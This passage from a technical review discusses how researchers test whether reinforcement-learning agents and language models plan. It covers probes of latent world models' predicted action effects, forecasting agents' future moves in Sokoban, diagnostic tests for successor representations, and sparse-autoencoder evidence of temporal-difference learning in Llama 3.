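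They speculate that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent richer representations of values and policies, with search playing a limited role. Hamrick and colleagues' finding that search helps most during training is broadly consistent with this. Even so, in He and colleagues' experiments, MuZero played substantially better throughout training with its complete search, including the value network, than with the policy network alone, although the model used in the search was only locally accurate.

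### Right about the present, wrong about actions

A world model's hidden state can represent the present correctly even when the model mispredicts what an action will change. For example, a probe might read "no key" from a corridor agent's hidden state at cell 2, where the agent has no key, but the model might fail to predict that stepping into cell 3 gives the agent a key. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) develops a test for this kind of error.

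In one experiment with Cheetah, a simulated running robot, Vakalis studied the speed of the robot's torso. She ran the same variations in the motor commands through the simulator and the learned model, starting both from the same state. After five steps, she used a probe to read the speed from the real and imagined end states. Before judging the model, she checked that the probe could read the current speed and detect the real effects of the actions, because a weak probe could make a good model look bad.

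The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. For the effects of actions, a negative value means the predictions are worse than predicting no effect. LeWorldModel learns to predict video without rewards, while PreJEPA predicts the features of a fixed, pretrained image network. In the Finger task, a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge, and the probe estimates the object's speed.

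| Task and model | Current speed | Real effect of actions | Imagined effect of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | passed the check | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

LeWorldModel's failure on Cheetah would have been easy to miss because, overall, its features changed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the part of the change that the speed probe reads was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. PreJEPA instead predicted effects that were too small. Every version in the table was less accurate than a reading from the real end state, but whether a version failed severely depended on the model, the task and the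 random starting weights.

Accurate reward predictions did not rule out errors of this kind. Vakalis also tested five sizes of TD-MPC2, the latent planner, on Cheetah, using a coarser test that measured errors in several physical quantities. Versions with larger errors tended to earn lower returns (rank correlation −0.90), although all five predicted rewards about equally well. The largest version had some of the best reward predictions but the worst predictions of physical quantities, and its return collapsed. This evidence is correlational and comes from only five related models on one task.

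On the same coarse test, LeWorldModel had less than half of TD-MPC2's error, even though it failed severely when Vakalis compared the effects of individual actions. How accurate a model looks can therefore depend on which predictions the researcher checks. Vakalis did not test MuZero, and she doesn't claim that wrongly predicted action effects caused any planner to fail.

Researchers could make the same comparison in model-free agents. Reading the positions of walls and keys with a probe does not show whether such an agent predicts what its actions will change.

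### Predicting an agent's next moves

If an agent plans, its plan should help an observer predict what it will do. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests this with four agents that play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan with a learned model, but Thinker learns how to use its model instead of following a fixed search procedure. DRC is the recurrent network that builds routes in its memory. The team classes IMPALA, an ordinary model-free network used here without memory, as a non-planner.

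For each agent, they trained a separate predictor to forecast the next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. The predictor saw the current board and the action the agent had just chosen. In some tests, it also received information from inside the agent: the most visited line of play in MuZero's search, all the lines of play Thinker had simulated, or the activations of DRC and IMPALA.

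With 50,000 training examples, MuZero's plan raised the predictor's accuracy from 40 to 87 per cent, and Thinker's plans brought a similar gain. The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. Because IMPALA's helped at all, a gain of this kind isn't evidence of planning. Chung and colleagues point out that activations may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

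Another of the predictor's tasks was to forecast whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve these forecasts. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the blue colour because it had no effect on the reward.

That explanation is incomplete for DRC, because the predictor could see the blue square on the board and needed the activations only to find the agent's route. Bush and colleagues could read such routes square by square. The predictor may have lost this detail because it compressed the board and the activations separately before combining them. The DRC agent had also trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as the one Bush and colleagues examined.

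An observer can also predict an agent's behavior by running a copy of its policy in a learned model of the game. This worked even better for DRC and IMPALA than reading the agents' plans did for MuZero and Thinker. The learned model was almost perfect, and the agents always took their most probable action, so the copies behaved almost exactly like the originals. But the method would work just as well for a purely reactive policy, so we can't tell from its success whether an agent plans.

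Chung and colleagues then made the game harder to model in three tests, by using a much smaller model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the player up to one square away from its true position. Predictions of actions generally lost less accuracy when they relied on a planner's own plans than when they relied on simulation. A planner may follow a plan even if the predictions behind it are wrong, whereas a policy running in a faulty model encounters boards unlike any it has seen and may behave differently. The results for the blue square were mixed.

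These robustness tests used only one trained agent of each kind. The team had also trained MuZero's model to predict images of the board, which may have made its plans easier to use than those of an ordinary MuZero agent. The results still show that a plan can predict an agent's actions well without predicting their consequences accurately.

### Four signs of a successor representation

A successor representation has no search tree, so researchers need to identify it from the values it encodes. Suppose a network controls the agent in the corridor, the agent always goes right, and the discount is 0.9. If the network has a successor representation, a linear probe at cell 0 should be able to read the expected discounted visits to each cell, such as 0.81 for cell 2 and 0 for cell −1. A map of distances would instead show cell −1 as close, because it is only one step away.

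This test is too easy if the layout never changes. If the network has one unit for each cell, a linear probe can learn a separate list of outputs for each unit and reproduce the entire successor table. The information about future visits would then be in the probe, not the network. Testing the probe on layouts it wasn't trained on makes this less likely.

Predicted future visits should also change with the policy, even if the dynamics stay the same. If the agent learns to go left instead, the prediction for cell 2 should fall from 0.81 to 0, while a model of each action's effect would not change. A stored plan would also change, so this test can distinguish successor predictions from a transition model but not from a plan.

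Adding a barrier, such as a wall between cells 2 and 3, can help with that distinction. A model of single steps could register the wall after one collision, and a planner could use the updated model immediately. A successor representation that learns by one-step corrections takes much longer to adjust, because its target for cell 2 includes its own old prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1, each collision reduces the predicted visits from cell 2 to cell 3 by only 1 per cent, so halving them takes 69 collisions. The predictions at cell 0 lag even further. Replay would speed this up. A network that learns everything slowly would also respond late, so researchers should check that the same network adapts quickly to a new reward.

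The last sign is that editing the predictions changes the agent's choices as the theory predicts. For example, the earlier agent that stores successor features for both "always left" and "always right" values going left at 0.41 and going right at 0.66 when each step in cell −2 earns 0.05. Doubling the predicted visits to cell −2 raises its value for going left to 0.81, so the agent should turn left. The same edit should have no effect if cell −2 earns nothing. If the agent turns left in both cases, the edit probably changed a direction signal rather than a prediction that the agent combines with rewards.

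### From the hippocampus to Llama

Neuroscientists have used the successor representation to model the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 proposal by Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman that the hippocampus acts as a predictive map. It also cites experiments in which people saw sequences of stimuli generated from a hidden graph. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, came to resemble the way a random walk spreads over the graph, as a successor representation would.

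That resemblance is correlational. When the experimenter chooses the sequence, the results also can't show whether the brain's predictions depend on a person's own policy. A stronger test would use an animal that always runs right along a corridor and then learns to run left. A brain cell that encodes future visits to one place should be active as the animal approaches that place, but not after it has passed. When the animal changes direction, the cell should become active on the other side of that place, even though the corridor is the same.

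Demircan and colleagues gave a similar graph task to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. The graph had 15 nodes in three tightly connected groups of five, and the model read 401 stops of a random walk, predicting the next node each time. After about 100 steps, its predictions were nearly as good as possible. Its activations also reflected the layout of the whole graph, including which nodes connected the groups, although next-node prediction doesn't require this.

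To study how Llama represented the graph, the team used sparse autoencoders to split its activations into features. They compared these features with two simple learners. One learned a successor representation by temporal-difference learning, which uses the same kind of one-step correction as Q-learning, and the other learned the table of transitions. The table below shows the highest correlation between any feature and each quantity.

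| Quantity | Highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition table | 0.49 |
| Error signal used to learn the successor representation | 0.60 |
| Surprise at the next node, given the transition table | 0.18 |

The successor account fits better, especially for the error signal. However, a random walk crosses each link about equally often in both directions, so the nodes that tend to come soon after a given node also tend to come just before it. A code that records which nodes appear close together in the text would therefore resemble a successor representation. A walk that always goes the same way round a ring would distinguish the two, because the next node would be one step ahead and the previous node almost a full lap ahead.

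Demircan and colleagues also switched off the feature that correlated best with the error signal, which lowered the accuracy of next-node predictions from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. This is a substantial loss, because with about four equally likely next nodes, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 25 per cent of the time. The remaining features also correlated less with the successor representation.

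The intervention shows that the feature matters for predicting the walk. But the experiment doesn't test whether Llama uses long-run predictions to reach a goal, because Llama didn't choose where to go and predicting the next node requires only one-step transitions. The walk also followed one random rule on an unchanging graph, so the experiment couldn't show how the representation responds to a new policy or a barrier.

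Llama did make choices in another of the team's experiments, a small game in which it picked left or right twice to earn a reward. Q-learning explained these choices better than either a short-sighted version that considered only immediate rewards or a tendency to repeat earlier actions. None of these three explanations involves planning. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with Q-learning's error signal, and switching it off reduced Llama's rewards. This is causal evidence about choices, but it concerns learning reward values, not predicting future visits.

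In some versions of the game, the rewards or the routes changed halfway through, and the feature jumped when something unexpected happened. This shows that the network detects unexpected events, but a researcher would need a revaluation test to look for successor predictions.

### Computations stored in memory

A transformer can also learn to solve a new navigation task from a record of past steps in its input, without changing its weights. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to do this. It received a list of an exploring agent's steps, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. It then received a starting state and had to output the best action. During training, it was given the correct actions, so the planning needed to find them had already been done outside the transformer.

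In one set of tasks, the agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward. The layout stayed the same across tasks, but the codes for the squares and the position of the reward changed. On new tasks, the transformer performed almost as well as possible after encountering the reward once. When the record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for a chance policy. Some shortcuts went through squares missing from the record. Predictions learned only from the recorded steps could not cover these squares, so the transformer must have relied on what it had learned about the grid in training.

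The other tasks used mazes that branch like a tree. In these, Fang and Rajan found that the transformer could reach the reward from places the explorer had visited only after its last encounter with the reward. A Q-learning agent trained on the same record did worse from these places. Suppose an explorer in the corridor without keys starts at cell 2, finds a reward at cell 4 and then walks back to cell 0. The record includes a step left from cell 2 to cell 1 but no step right from cell 1. Q-learning therefore has no recorded path from cell 1 to the reward, and a successor representation learned only from this walk would predict no visit to cell 4 from there. An agent that has learned that a step right reverses a step left can still get back to the reward.

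Fang and Rajan conclude that the transformer stores the results of intermediate computations in its memory of the recorded steps, then retrieves them when it has to act. This strategy differs from both standard model-free learning and standard model-based planning. The starting state comes last in the input, so these stored results cannot depend on it and have to be useful for many possible starting points.

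The transformer does some of its work when it reads the record and the rest when it chooses an action, which makes it hard to classify. An agent with successor features also does much of its work in advance, but its stored predictions don't depend on the rewards. A researcher can test for such predictions by moving the reward while keeping the recorded walk the same. Stored successor predictions should stay the same, whereas stored directions to the reward should change. If some stored values stay the same, the researcher can edit them and check whether the choice of action changes as the predicted visits and the new reward imply.
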